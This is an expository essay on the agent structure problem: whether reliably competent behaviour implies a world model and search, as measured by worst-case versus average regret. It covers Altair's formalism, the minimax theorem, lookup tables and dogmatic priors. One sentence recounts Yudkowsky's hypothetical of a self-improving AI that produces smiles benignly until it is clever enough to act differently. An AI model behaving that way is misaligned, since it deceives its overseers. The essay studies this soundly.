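# Worst-case and average competence as evidence of agent-like internal structure

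## Whether competent behaviour implies an agent-like interior

The agent structure problem is an open question in agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that studies goal-directed systems in general. The question is whether a system that reliably achieves goals must have an agent-like interior, with a model of its surroundings, a representation of what it values, and a process that uses both to choose actions. Easy goals don't seem to require such an interior, since a thermostat can hold a room at twenty degrees with little more than a metal strip and a switch. The hard part is determining how demanding a task must be before it requires this structure.

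*Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, a research group working on the question, calls the claim that competent behaviour implies an agent-like interior a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has yet agreed on a mathematical statement of it. The group cares whether it is true because developers usually train a machine-learning system until it reaches some level of performance, which is a fact about its behaviour. If the conjecture is roughly true, that level of performance puts a lower bound on how agent-like the system is inside, and the group takes agent-like systems to be the dangerous ones. If it is false, some systems could perform well across a wide range of situations without being agent-like inside, and society might prefer to build those.

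### Behaviour, structure and the basic terms

Behaviour, in this literature, means the function from what a system has observed to what it does. A mathematical function is a set of input-output pairs and doesn't specify how the outputs are produced. The expressions x + x and 2x have the same behaviour but different structures. So do quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list for every input by different steps. *Behavior versus structure*, another Dovetail page, makes the general point that infinitely many algorithms implement each computable function. Someone who has watched a system on a sample of inputs knows the function on that sample, but the algorithm determines what the system does on all the other inputs.

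The conjecture claims only that competent behaviour implies agent-like structure. The converse is false, as *Unsuccessful agents* points out, because a program that actually picks whichever action scores best by its own measure of outcomes is still structurally an agent in a world where none of its actions can help.

A *policy* is any rule that maps what a system has observed so far, and its goal if someone gives it one, to its next action. In a maze, "turn left at every junction" is a policy. An *environment*, such as a particular maze, receives the actions and sends back observations. An *environment class* is the set of environments used to judge the policy, such as all mazes that fit on a ten-by-ten grid.

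*Regret* is the shortfall from the best achievable performance. In the recent theorems about world models, it equals 1 minus the achieved success probability divided by the best achievable one. If the best possible policy gets out of a dark maze in time with probability 0.8 and another policy does so with probability 0.6, the second has regret 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. One of those theorems, in *General agents contain world models* (2025), assumes bounded regret partly because a tester can measure competence from outside. Assuming instead that the system acts consistently with some internal model comes close to assuming the conclusion.

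A *world model* is information inside a policy that is enough to predict, within some error, how the environment responds to actions. A robot that stores the floor plan of its maze has one, because the plan is enough to predict when a step north would hit a wall.

*Search* is a process that takes in a goal and finds a plan for it when the plan is needed, instead of recalling a stored response. This definition follows John Wentworth's 2022 post *What's General-Purpose Search*. The standard example is a route planner, which can find roads from Los Angeles to Seattle or between any other two cities on its map. Good search algorithms solve smaller problems on the way, such as finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and use rough estimates to decide which of these deserve attention. They do very little listing of whole plans and throwing out the bad ones, and Wentworth wrote the post because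 many readers pictured search that way. A person planning a trip to the grocery store works similarly, finding a free hour first and then picking the shop.

A *lookup table* is a policy that stores one action for each listed input and a default action for all others. A maze table might contain the row "after wall, wall, opening: go right". A table needs 2²⁰ rows, a little over a million, to list every possible run of twenty yes-or-no observations. A lookup table can only apply some naive interpolation to an input outside its list, as *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) observes, whereas a system that models its surroundings can reason about the new case.

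A *narrow heuristic* is a simple rule that works in part of an environment class and fails outside it. Keeping one hand on the left wall gets a walker out of any maze without loops. Add loops and the same rule can send the walker round and round a free-standing block of wall. (Writers on search algorithms also use "heuristic" for an estimate that guides a search, such as the straight-line distance to the exit. A narrow heuristic does without the search altogether.)

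The intuition behind the conjecture is that a sequence of actions that leads to a good outcome in one environment will probably make things worse in some other environment. A policy that does well in both must therefore use its observations to tell them apart and choose its actions accordingly. According to *Agent*, another Dovetail page, this means the policy must have some kind of model of its environment. That last step is doubtful, because the wall-follower also acts differently in different mazes, and it does so by touch, without a map. The argument establishes only that a successful policy has to react to what it observes, which a lookup table also does.

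### Garrabrant's question and Wentworth's problem

In agent foundations, the question goes back to a short 2019 post in which the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He thought the question was badly specified, so he asked for definitions of its vague terms that would make the implication true, useful and faithful to the original idea. He mostly expected that nobody could find them, but thought the attempt worthwhile. Making the implication true is easy on its own, since one can define agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. He tentatively suggested defining an agent-like architecture as something that has a world model and a goal and searches over its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

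The obvious objection is a giant lookup table that lists the action a competent agent would take for every possible history of observations. It behaves exactly like an agent but contains only a list. Garrabrant did not count this as a direct counterexample, because something has to produce the table, and perhaps the only way to do that is for something with an agent-like architecture to search for it. A program that prints every possible table does not refute the conjecture either, since something then has to pick out the good one. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention.

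Rescuing the claim this way makes it less informative about AI systems. Human engineers build every AI system, so each one has an agent in its causal history, and the longer version holds for all of them while leaving open what any particular system contains. In the discussion of the question, a reader raised the example of the Sphex wasp, an insect known for repeating one fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The example raises the question of whether the wasp is an agent or the product of a search that evolution carried out. Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as agent-like, though he suspected that evolution alone might not get much further than wasps. This position is coherent, but anyone who wants to learn about the inside of a given policy needs the stronger claim about the program itself.

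Wentworth had been pursuing that stronger claim for some time. His *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed a research programme to find results showing which kinds of agent are favoured by natural selection, machine-learning training or market pressure in a broad class of environments. It listed Garrabrant's question, almost word for word, among the questions these results should answer. The term "selection theorem" now covers any proof that a system which passes a stated performance test must have a stated internal property. In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise statement of the claim with a full proof or disproof, and Wentworth explained what he would accept as a solution in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022).

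Some systems steer far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of their possible states, as a courier firm does when it brings a parcel that could have ended up anywhere to one address. The claim is that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, and that this probability approaches 1 as the system grows or as the selection pressure that produced it increases.

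Kwa's wording of the premise, which Wentworth had copied, lacked the word "robustly" and so admitted some odd cases. A black hole, for example, steers a great deal of distant matter into a small region. Alex Flint, another researcher, described a computer with no planner inside that waits for a day and then uses a prepared security exploit to take over many machines. Adam Jermyn replied that the takeover works only until somebody patches the flaw, while a system able to plan would find another. Thane Ruthenis suggested that the premise should require the system to steer the world "robustly", and gave the example of a thermostat that keeps its room warm even when a hostile human civilisation is trying to cool it. Wentworth amended the post and replied that he had meant to include the condition from the start.

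The repaired conjecture therefore depends on the word "robustly", which nobody in the exchange defined. Jermyn's objection calls for a system that still succeeds when circumstances change, but Ruthenis's thermostat has to succeed against opponents trying to make it fail, which is a much stronger requirement.

Wentworth specified the conclusion much more exactly. He gives no credit for proofs of mere behavioural equivalence, such as the coherence theorems of decision theory and the Good Regulator theorem, a control theory result usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A coherence theorem shows that any strategy that no other strategy dominates makes the same choices as some maximiser of expected utility (the probability-weighted average payoff). A table that lists those choices satisfies the theorem equally well. Wentworth wants a proof that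 the system has separable parts, namely a search process that exchanges only goals and plans with the rest of the system, and a world model that takes in observations and answers the search's queries. This is a stronger requirement than the definition of a world model given above, which requires only that the predictive information be somewhere in the system. A proof could show that the information is present without showing that there is a separate world model, and Flint replied to the post with a recipe for a planner that never stores an overall world model.

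He also set a higher bar for disproof than for proof. A proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to work in all of them. Citing Rice's theorem is not enough, for instance. The theorem shows that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs do, but real agents and environments are far from arbitrary. He would also reject a proof that assumes an environment with no hidden state, because hidden state is very common in everyday life.

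### Altair's formalism

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), a post from an AI Safety Camp project, Alex Altair tried to state this question mathematically. The post uses the standard reinforcement learning setting, in which the environment has a state and the policy has a memory. At each time step, the environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and emits an action, and the environment changes state in response. In the simplest version, every observation and every action is a single bit.

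We run each policy π in a class POL for t steps in every environment in a class ENV. A function perf(π, t) maps the resulting trajectories, one per environment, to a single number. We keep only the policies for which this number is at least some threshold r.

Lookup tables survive this filter, because any policy that performs well has a table version which performs identically. Altair therefore adds a limit on description length, the number of symbols it takes to write a policy down, and is left with

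POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}.

A full table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, so its length grows exponentially with time, and a tight enough bound n rules it out.

Taking limits requires two changes to the filter. First, n must be at least the length of some genuine agent, because no policy performs well if n is too small. Second, the threshold r cannot rise indefinitely, because only finitely many action sequences are possible in t steps and a high enough r would eliminate every policy. Altair therefore replaces r with δ, the gap between a policy's performance and the ideal.

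The last ingredient is a function struct that assigns each policy a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1, with 1 for an ideal agent and presumably 0 for a lookup table. The theorem he would like supplies a function ε(t, δ, n) such that every surviving policy satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n).

If ε came out at 0.3 for some trained network, the network would have at least 0.7 of the structure of an ideal agent. Anyone who knew its size, how long it had run and how well it had done could work this out without looking inside. The constant ε = 1 satisfies the inequality and says nothing, so the hope is that ε shrinks towards 0 as the running time grows and the performance gap closes. (Altair's formula sends δ to infinity. Since δ measures a shortfall, the limit that matches his intention sends it to 0.)

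He does not call this a conjecture. The function struct is not yet defined, and he acknowledges that a set of policies may reach perfect performance in the limit without any agent structure.

Altair also leaves the function perf undefined, requiring only that if every state one policy leads to is worse than every state another leads to, the first policy must score lower. The average score over environments and the score in the worst environment both meet that condition, but they can select different policies. Suppose ENV contains a thousand mazes. One policy has zero regret in 990 of them and never gets out of the other ten, where its regret is 1. A second policy has regret 0.05 in every maze. Their average regrets are 0.01 and 0.05, so a filter on the average with δ = 0.02 keeps only the first policy. Their worst regrets are 1 and 0.05, so a filter on the worst case with δ = 0.1 keeps only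 the second. The first policy could easily be a wall-follower, if ten of the mazes have loops that trap it.

Altair leans towards the average. He calls expected utility the most natural measure, which requires a probability for each environment. Equal probabilities work for a finite class of environments but not for an infinite one, so he would weight environments by something like their description length, and he wants a distribution that an agent could reasonably anticipate. Because probabilities add up to 1, for any δ above 0, the environments past some point in an infinite list have a total probability below δ. With regret capped at 1, a policy could fail in every environment past that point and still meet the conjecture's condition.

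Elsewhere in the same post he considers ruling out tables by requiring robustness instead of brevity, since any finite table may lack the rows needed for some larger class of environments. This idea fits the stricter reading, which requires a policy to do well in every environment of the class. Ruthenis's thermostat fits a third reading, in which the environment contains an opponent that adapts to the policy's actions. Which of these readings, if any, make a world model or a search process necessary, and which could a table or a wall-follower satisfy?

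## Three ways to require good performance

Each reading of "robustly" builds on the regret of one policy π in one environment μ, written R(π, μ). The world-model theorems define regret as a ratio. Work on reinforcement learning more often uses a difference, as Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) do in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*:

R(π, μ) = U*(μ) − U(π, μ).

Here U(π, μ) is the policy's expected score in environment μ, and U*(μ) is the best score any policy could reach there if its designer knew μ in advance. The two definitions agree whenever the best score is 1, as it is in every maze below, and the results in this section hold for both.

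Regret has an advantage over the raw score in worst-case analysis. The maximin rule, studied by the statistician Abraham Wald, ranks each option by the worst that can happen if one chooses it, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains. If one possible environment is a maze with no exit, every policy scores 0 there, so all policies have the same worst score and the rule is indifferent between them. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) also points out this weakness. Regret avoids this problem because even the best possible policy scores 0 in that maze, so every policy has zero regret there. (The ratio version gives 0/0, which has to count as 0 by convention.) Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret for the same reason. If an opponent could choose the environment and only the score counted, the opponent would pick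 one in which all rewards are zero.

### The definitions

*Worst-case competence* at level δ over an environment class ENV means

R(π, μ) ≤ δ for every μ in ENV.

*Average competence* at level δ under a distribution β, which gives each environment a probability β(μ), means

Σ β(μ) R(π, μ) ≤ δ,

with the sum running over all environments in the class. Statisticians call this sum the Bayesian regret. An integral replaces it when the environments form a continuous family.

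In both formulas, μ can stand for a pair of an environment and a goal if the policy receives a goal. For example, a delivery robot that works in one building but may have to go to any room faces varying goals in a fixed environment, which is the case that *General agents contain world models* treats. A robot that always looks for the exit, in a different building each day, faces varying environments with a fixed goal.

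The formulas differ in how the environments are chosen. For average competence, β is set without reference to the policy, for example by the test's designer or by the everyday circumstances that determine which buildings a robot ends up in. Worst-case competence has to hold even in the environment an opponent would pick after studying the policy.

An *adaptive adversary* makes a move yₜ at each step t after seeing the policy's earlier actions. A fixed rule for making such moves is formally an environment, so one could put every such rule into ENV and require worst-case competence. Hardly any policy would pass, because one opponent locks the robot in for good if its first turn is left, another does so if its first turn is right, and the robot cannot tell them apart before it turns.

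Researchers in online learning, the study of step-by-step prediction with no assumptions about where the data come from, therefore use a weaker benchmark. They fix a list of N comparison policies and ask how each would have done against the moves that the opponent actually made. If ℓ(a, y) is the loss, between 0 and 1, from taking action a when the opponent plays y, competence at level δ over T steps means

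(1/T) Σ ℓ(aₜ, yₜ) − minᵢ (1/T) Σ ℓ(aₜⁱ, yₜ) ≤ δ

for every rule the opponent might follow, on average over any coin tosses the policy makes. Here aₜⁱ is the action that comparison policy i would have taken at step t. The formula ignores the possibility that other actions would have provoked other moves.

### From the worst case to the average, and back

A policy that is worst-case competent at level δ is also average-competent at level δ under every distribution, because a weighted average of regrets that are all at most δ is itself at most δ.

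The reverse also holds if average competence covers *every* distribution, because one of them puts all its probability on the policy's worst environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues state the two halves together as an equation:

max over μ of R(π, μ) = max over β of Σ β(μ) R(π, μ).

Average competence under a single distribution is much weaker. Suppose the average regret is d. An environment of probability m contributes m × R(π, μ) to the average, and the other contributions cannot be negative, so

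R(π, μ) ≤ d/m.

With d = 0.01, an environment of probability 1/4 can have regret of at most 0.04. For an environment of probability 1/1,000 the limit is 10, which is useless because regret never exceeds 1 here. In general, the bound on the average restricts only environments with probability greater than d.

If average regret is at most d, Markov's inequality implies that regret exceeds t on at most a share d/t of the distribution, because a larger share would push the average above d. This bound doesn't depend on any particular environment. With d = 0.01, regret is above one half on at most 2% of the distribution, but the inequality doesn't identify which 2%.

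A similar argument covers a change of distribution. If no environment becomes more than K times as probable as before, average regret under the new distribution is at most K × d. For example, suppose a robot has an average regret of 0.01 on test mazes, 1% of which have loops, and then works in a town where 5% do. K is 5, so its average regret in the town is at most 0.05. Moving all the probability to a single environment of old probability m makes K equal to 1/m, which gives the bound d/m again.

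A low enough average regret therefore guarantees low regret in every environment, but how low it must be depends on the size of the class. With N equally likely environments, an average of at most δ/N ensures that regret is at most δ in each one. For a thousand mazes and δ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.00005. For an infinite list of environments, no positive threshold on the average guarantees regret of at most δ in all of them.

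### The minimax theorem

Two mazes look identical from the inside, and each has a single junction, but the exit is on the left in the first and on the right in the second. Always turning left has regret 0 in the first maze and 1 in the second, and always turning right has the reverse, so every deterministic policy has a worst-case regret of 1. Tossing a coin at the junction gives regret 1/2 in both mazes, which is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve.

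Now suppose an opponent must announce a distribution over the two mazes before anyone designs the policy. If the exit is on the left with probability 0.7, the policy that always turns left has an average regret of only 0.3. The opponent does best with equal probabilities, which give every policy an average regret of 1/2. Statisticians call this a *least favourable distribution*, one that makes the best policy's expected regret as high as possible. The lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve is also 1/2.

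The minimax theorem generalises the equality:

min over π of [max over μ of R(π, μ)] = max over β of [min over π of Σ β(μ) R(π, μ)].

Half of it is easy to prove. Let π* be the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, v. Under any distribution over environments, the average regret of π* is at most v, and the best policy for that distribution does at least as well, so the right-hand side cannot exceed v. The harder half is to show that under some distribution, every policy has an average regret of at least v. A randomised policy picks a deterministic policy at random, so its average regret is linear in the probabilities of those policies and, separately, in the probabilities of the environments. John von Neumann's 1928 theorem on two-player zero-sum games requires this form.

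The theorem needs randomised policies. Without the coin in the example, the left side would be 1 and the right side 1/2. A commenter on *beyond bayesians and frequentists*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, objected that worst-case analysis is often unfair to deterministic programs, because the opponent can read them in full but can't see a random program's coin tosses. Steinhardt replied that in practice it is easy to keep a source of randomness private, and harder to keep anything else about one's actions unpredictable.

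The problem must also be finite or compact. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the equality for finitely many environments with finitely many states and actions and a fixed running time. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends it to infinite classes of environments that are compact (roughly, bounded and containing their limits), provided regret is bounded and varies continuously across environments.

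When the class of environments is infinite, low average regret can be achievable under every distribution while low worst-case regret is impossible. Suppose a robot has to load batteries before it enters a corridor n metres long, where n can be any whole number. Each battery lasts a metre, and there is no penalty for carrying extra ones. If the robot's designer knows the distribution over lengths, she can load enough batteries to cover all but an arbitrarily small part of the probability, which brings the average regret as close to 0 as she likes. But for any way of choosing the number of batteries, even a random one, some corridors are so long that the robot almost always fails, so the worst-case regret is 1. If no corridor is longer than a kilometre, the gap disappears, because a thousand batteries are always enough. Altair would prefer an infinite class for the agent structure problem,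 so the same gap may arise in his formalism.

Wald brought this theory into statistics. His 1939 paper already defined loss functions, prior distributions, the rules that do best on average under a prior, and minimax rules, according to the University of St Andrews' *Abraham Wald*. Ten years later, Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used theorems about zero-sum games to show that minimax solutions exist under weak conditions, and managed without compactness of the set of possible worlds in the discrete case. (The corridor problem escapes his result because the loads are unlimited as well as the lengths.)

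Andrew Yao applied the idea to algorithms in 1977, with inputs in the role of environments. Ben-David and Blais (2020), in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*, summarise his principle for yes-or-no functions with finitely many inputs. For any permitted error rate, some distribution over inputs makes the function as hard to compute on average as it is in the worst case. Yao's hard distribution depends on the error rate, and one that is hard at one rate may be much easier at another. Ben-David and Blais prove that, under many natural measures of computational complexity, a single distribution is hard at every error rate.

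The theorem equates the two best achievable regrets, but a policy that does best under the least favourable distribution can still be a poor worst-case policy. Always turning left, for example, has an average regret of 1/2 when the two mazes are equally likely, which is the lowest any policy can achieve, but its worst-case regret is 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues stress this point and illustrate it with a small problem that has two possible environments. Two policies were best replies to the least favourable distribution, and each was the better choice for distributions on one side of it. The minimax policy was a mixture of the two and had the same regret in both environments.

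An average requirement fixes the distribution of environments without regard to the policy, while a worst-case requirement lets an opponent choose it after studying the policy. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proves a more general result about decision rules that never prefer one policy to another if every outcome of the first is worse than every outcome of the second. These rules are exactly the ones that can be expressed as a procedure for generating environments, possibly one that depends on the policy. Altair put essentially no other condition on his performance measure, so choosing a measure for the conjecture amounts to choosing how the mazes are generated.

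### A thousand mazes

The wall-follower is also Altair's example of why an environment class has to be diverse. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* points out that "stay against the left wall" always succeeds in mazes without loops, and plainly has nothing interesting to do with agency. The rule works because all the walls of such a maze connect to the outer wall, so a walker who keeps one hand on the wall eventually passes along every corridor and reaches the exit.

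In the earlier example of a thousand equally likely mazes, ten had loops that trapped the wall-follower. Suppose each of those ten has its exit on an island, a block of wall separate from the outer wall, so a walker who follows the outer wall never touches the island. The rule's average regret is still 0.01 and its worst-case regret is still 1.

A second policy stores 1,000 routes. Suppose each maze has a number painted at its entrance, and the policy looks up the number and follows the matching route. It gets out every time, with a regret of 0 both on average and in the worst case. A worst-case requirement over a class that someone can list therefore doesn't exclude a lookup table, at least until the list is too long to store.

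Under the third policy, the robot draws a map as it goes and uses it to find the exit. Mapping takes time, so the robot misses the deadline in a fifth of its runs, and the policy's regret is 0.2 in every kind of maze.

| Policy | Average regret, 1% looped mazes | Average regret, 30% looped mazes | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall rule | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Table of 1,000 routes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
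| Map-drawer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If a share p of the mazes have the exit on an island, the wall rule has average regret p and the map-drawer has 0.2, so the wall rule does better on average when p is below 20% and worse when p is above it. When p is 1%, an average test with δ = 0.05 accepts the wall rule and rejects the map-drawer, the only one of the three policies that draws a map. A worst-case test with δ = 0.25 rejects the wall rule and accepts the map-drawer for any p above zero.

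The minimax theorem is easy to check here if the only choices are the wall rule, the map-drawer and lotteries over the two. An opponent who picks p can force an average regret of at most 0.2, by setting p to 20% or more, because the map-drawer is always available. The lowest possible worst-case regret is also 0.2. When p is exactly 20%, the wall rule ties with the map-drawer, so it too is a best reply to a least favourable distribution, even though it fails completely on every island.

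When the route table is allowed, both sides of the equation drop to 0. The opponent's power depends on which policies are allowed, and a length limit like the one Altair proposes changes which policy wins as well as which ones are eligible.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports similar numbers from an experiment with trained policies. It studied policies that learn a proxy goal, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is, instead of the true goal of reaching the cheese. Only "distinguishing levels", where the two goals call for different behavior, can reveal which goal a policy has learned. When these made up 1% of a fixed training distribution, ordinary training produced policies that pursued the proxy. Training methods in which an adversary selects levels with high estimated regret produced policies that went for the cheese, because in nearly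 all cases the adversary selected distinguishing levels far more than 1% of the time. The adversary changed the share p of distinguishing levels, but not the levels themselves or what the policy could see in them.

### Guarantees or averages

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to ask for guarantees or for good average performance. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible worlds, and looks for methods that do best on average under it. Frequentist statistics looks for methods with guarantees that hold whichever world is real. Not everyone accepts that the two schools divide so neatly. Steinhardt argued for guarantees in the deliberately one-sided essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*.

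Steinhardt's main example is betting on horses, where a gambler can see other people's bets before placing his own. Steinhardt writes that after a relatively small number of races, the gambler can be certain of having done almost as well as the best of the other bettors, even if there are a billion of them and their results are correlated in complicated ways. Lecture slides by the economist Kasy give a method and a bound. The gambler weights each bettor by exp(−η × that bettor's losses so far), where η is a constant, and bets the weighted average. For a good choice of η, his average regret relative to the best of N bettors after T races is at most √(ln N / 2T). After a thousand races, that is about 0.10 with a billion bettors and 0.03 with ten. The bound holds whether the races are independent, correlated or rigged.

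Steinhardt compares the assumptions behind frequentist and Bayesian guarantees. If at least one of the advisers is good, the frequentist is guaranteed a small error. If the prior generated the data, the Bayesian is guaranteed to do at least as well as any other method. He thinks the Bayesian assumption is almost never true, and that it can be very hard to work out what a given prior implies.

The maze example gives this some support, since the wall rule's good average depends entirely on the figure of 1%, which someone had to supply. Experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues also support it. In small problems with 16 possible environments, the policy that did best under equal probabilities had a markedly higher worst-case regret than the minimax policy.

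But the gambler's regret is relative to his advisers, so if they are all hopeless he may be hopeless too. His guarantee holds for every possible sequence of races, but it limits only his *average* regret over the sequence. An average regret of 0.10 over a thousand races allows a total loss of 100 relative to the best adviser, which leaves ample room for a disaster in a single race. This is the d/m bound again, with each race as an environment of probability 1/1,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who defends the Bayesian view, raised this problem in the comments. He asked how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would handle a self-improving AI that maximises smiles, and that had always produced them by making people happy until it became clever enough to behave differently.

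Defenders of averages also argue that guarding against the worst case can cause more failures overall. Across the 1,000 mazes, the map-drawer fails about 200 times and the wall-follower fails ten times. Someone who cares equally about every trip and trusts the 1% figure should send out the wall-follower. Accepting more failures in 990 mazes to do better in the other ten makes sense only if the 1% is doubtful or the ten failures are much worse than ordinary ones.

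Their more theoretical argument is the complete class theorem. For any decision rule, some Bayesian rule does at least as well in every possible world. Steinhardt accepts the theorem but finds it of little use, since it doesn't identify the better rule, and a Bayesian rule with a poor prior can still perform badly. Yudkowsky answered that Bayesianism is meant as the background theory, so when a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. In finite problems, the minimax theorem provides that explanation for minimax policies. A minimax policy is always among the best replies to a least favourable distribution, so it also maximises an average, but under a very pessimistic prior. It is still disputed whether anyone has good reason to hold that prior.

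Steinhardt's earlier essay, *beyond bayesians and frequentists*, was more conciliatory. He recommended Bayesian methods when a good prior is available and good average performance is enough, and frequentist methods otherwise. One commenter compared the choice to the study of algorithms, where nobody argues about whether worst-case or average running time is the better measure. Real-time systems need strict guarantees, while typical running time is more informative for other uses.

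For the conjecture about agent structure, the choice of requirement also depends on what a developer can find out. A worst-case premise is stronger, so a theorem that starts from it can prove more about the policy's internal structure. But developers ordinarily test a policy by drawing environments at random and counting failures, which gives evidence about average performance. If a robot gets out of all 300 randomly drawn mazes, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of mazes under that distribution, but she can't rule out that it fails in some maze she didn't draw. She could test every maze in a class of a thousand, but if the class is too large to list, she needs some other argument, perhaps based on how the policy was produced, before she can apply a worst-case theorem to it.

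## How narrow heuristics pass an averaged test

Ten of the thousand mazes have loops, and the wall-follower never escapes them, yet its average regret is only 0.01. Any policy that handles the common cases can pass an averaged test like this, and there is a general method for building such a policy.

### Copying a competent policy on the common cases

Start with a competent policy π* whose average regret is d. Choose a set S of environments with total probability 1 − e, and list every history of observations and actions that π* could meet in them. The patched policy does whatever π* does after a history on the list, and takes one fixed action, such as standing still, after any other history. In the environments in S it never leaves the list, so it behaves exactly like π*. Elsewhere its regret can be as high as 1. Its average regret is therefore at most

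d + e.

If π* is optimal, d is 0 and the patch adds at most e to the average regret. A delivery robot that handles 98% of its jobs perfectly and drives down the stairs on the other 2% has an average regret of at most 0.02. A table of its policy contains no information about what would happen if the robot did something that isn't in the table.

Altair's limit on description length doesn't reliably rule out such policies. The full table for twenty yes-or-no observations has over a million rows. But if 1,000 runs account for 98% of the probability, a table for only those runs needs at most 20,000 rows, one for each step of each run.

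Whether a short table can pass depends on how probability is spread across the environments. Let N(δ) be the smallest number of environments whose total probability is at least 1 − δ. A table that is right in those environments has average regret of at most δ. If a million environments are equally likely, N(0.05) is 950,000. If there are infinitely many environments, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, N(0.05) is 5.

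Like the wall-follower, a patched policy can pass under one distribution and fail under another. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case, in which the policy ignores its observations. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full. A move is legal if the chosen column has room. When the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of all possible positions, because very few positions include a full column. If a tester draws only positions with six full columns, the same program makes an illegal move six times out of seven.

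### Averaging over every computable environment

One response is to choose a distribution so broad that no shortcut could exploit it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of this kind in 2007. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they averaged over all the computable ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the measure as

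Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν),

with the sum running over environments ν. (The 2007 version used a somewhat smaller class and no explicit discounting.) V(π, ν) is the total reward that policy π can expect in ν, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on a chosen reference machine. A reference machine is a universal Turing machine, which works roughly like a programming language. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

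The measure, Υ, adds up reward instead of regret, but it ranks policies in the same order because the average regret is a constant minus Υ. The highest-scoring policy is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under the same weights. No computer can run AIXI exactly.

Leike and Hutter prove that a finite lookup table can come arbitrarily close to the score of any policy, including AIXI. The table stores the policy's actions for the first k steps and then repeats one fixed action forever. It works like the patched policy, with late steps in place of rare environments. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before it, storing 459 steps keeps the loss below 0.01. The table would be far too large to build, so the result applies to the measure, not to any practical system.

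Their result about reference machines is more damaging. For any computable policy π and any ε > 0, some reference machine produces weights under which π scores within ε of the maximum, even if π does nothing.

The proof starts from an ordinary set of weights over environments. Let ξ be the environment that behaves like one drawn at random with those weights. Leike and Hutter construct a second environment that matches ξ as long as the agent does what π would do, and pays zero reward forever after the first deviation. They give this punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of η/2, for some small η. While the agent follows π, the two environments produce identical observations, so the agent never learns which one it is in. If it deviates, it gets nothing from the punishing environment and at most full reward from ξ, which averages to less than η. If it follows π, it gets whatever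 π earns in ξ. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice whenever π's expected reward in ξ exceeds η, and a small enough η guarantees this for all the steps that matter under the discounting. The best policy then copies π almost exactly, so π scores almost as well. Leike and Hutter call this weighting a dogmatic prior.

"Near the top" here means near the best score available under those weights, which may be low. Conversely, for any version of AIXI, Leike and Hutter find weights under which it scores at most ε while the best policy scores at least 1 − ε. They put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever.

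Changing the reference machine does much less harm in pure prediction, where it adds only a bounded number of errors on any computable sequence. This is because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent that never deviates from the policy π never learns what other actions would have led to.

Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind these results as unnatural, which leaves open what a natural machine is. One possible rule would require short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. By their bounds, running the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes only about ten extra bits when η is 1/1,000. The program for the opposite direction grows with the length of π's description, which is very short for a policy that does nothing, so the rule could still allow a dogmatic machine. The rule also requires choosing a standard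 machine, which raises the same question of what counts as natural. Restricting the class of environments isn't enough either, because *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes that don't contain ξ. It pairs each environment with a twin that punishes deviation and shifts most of the weight to the twins.

Altair's formalism has this problem too, since *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* suggests weighting environments by something like their description length. If δ measures the gap to the best-scoring policy, then under a dogmatic prior a policy that stands still passes for any δ, and it is also about as short as a policy can be. Altair could exclude dogmatic priors, but he would need a reason besides the fact that they make the conjecture false.

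Without weights on the environments, there is too little basis for comparing policies. Leike and Hutter also show that in the class of all computable environments, no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. For any two policies that behave differently, the class contains an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

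Vafa and colleagues tested what models learn from ordinary data, which nobody designs to reward shortcuts. They took the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and turned each ride into a sequence consisting of the origin, the destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. Their street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next item in a sequence.

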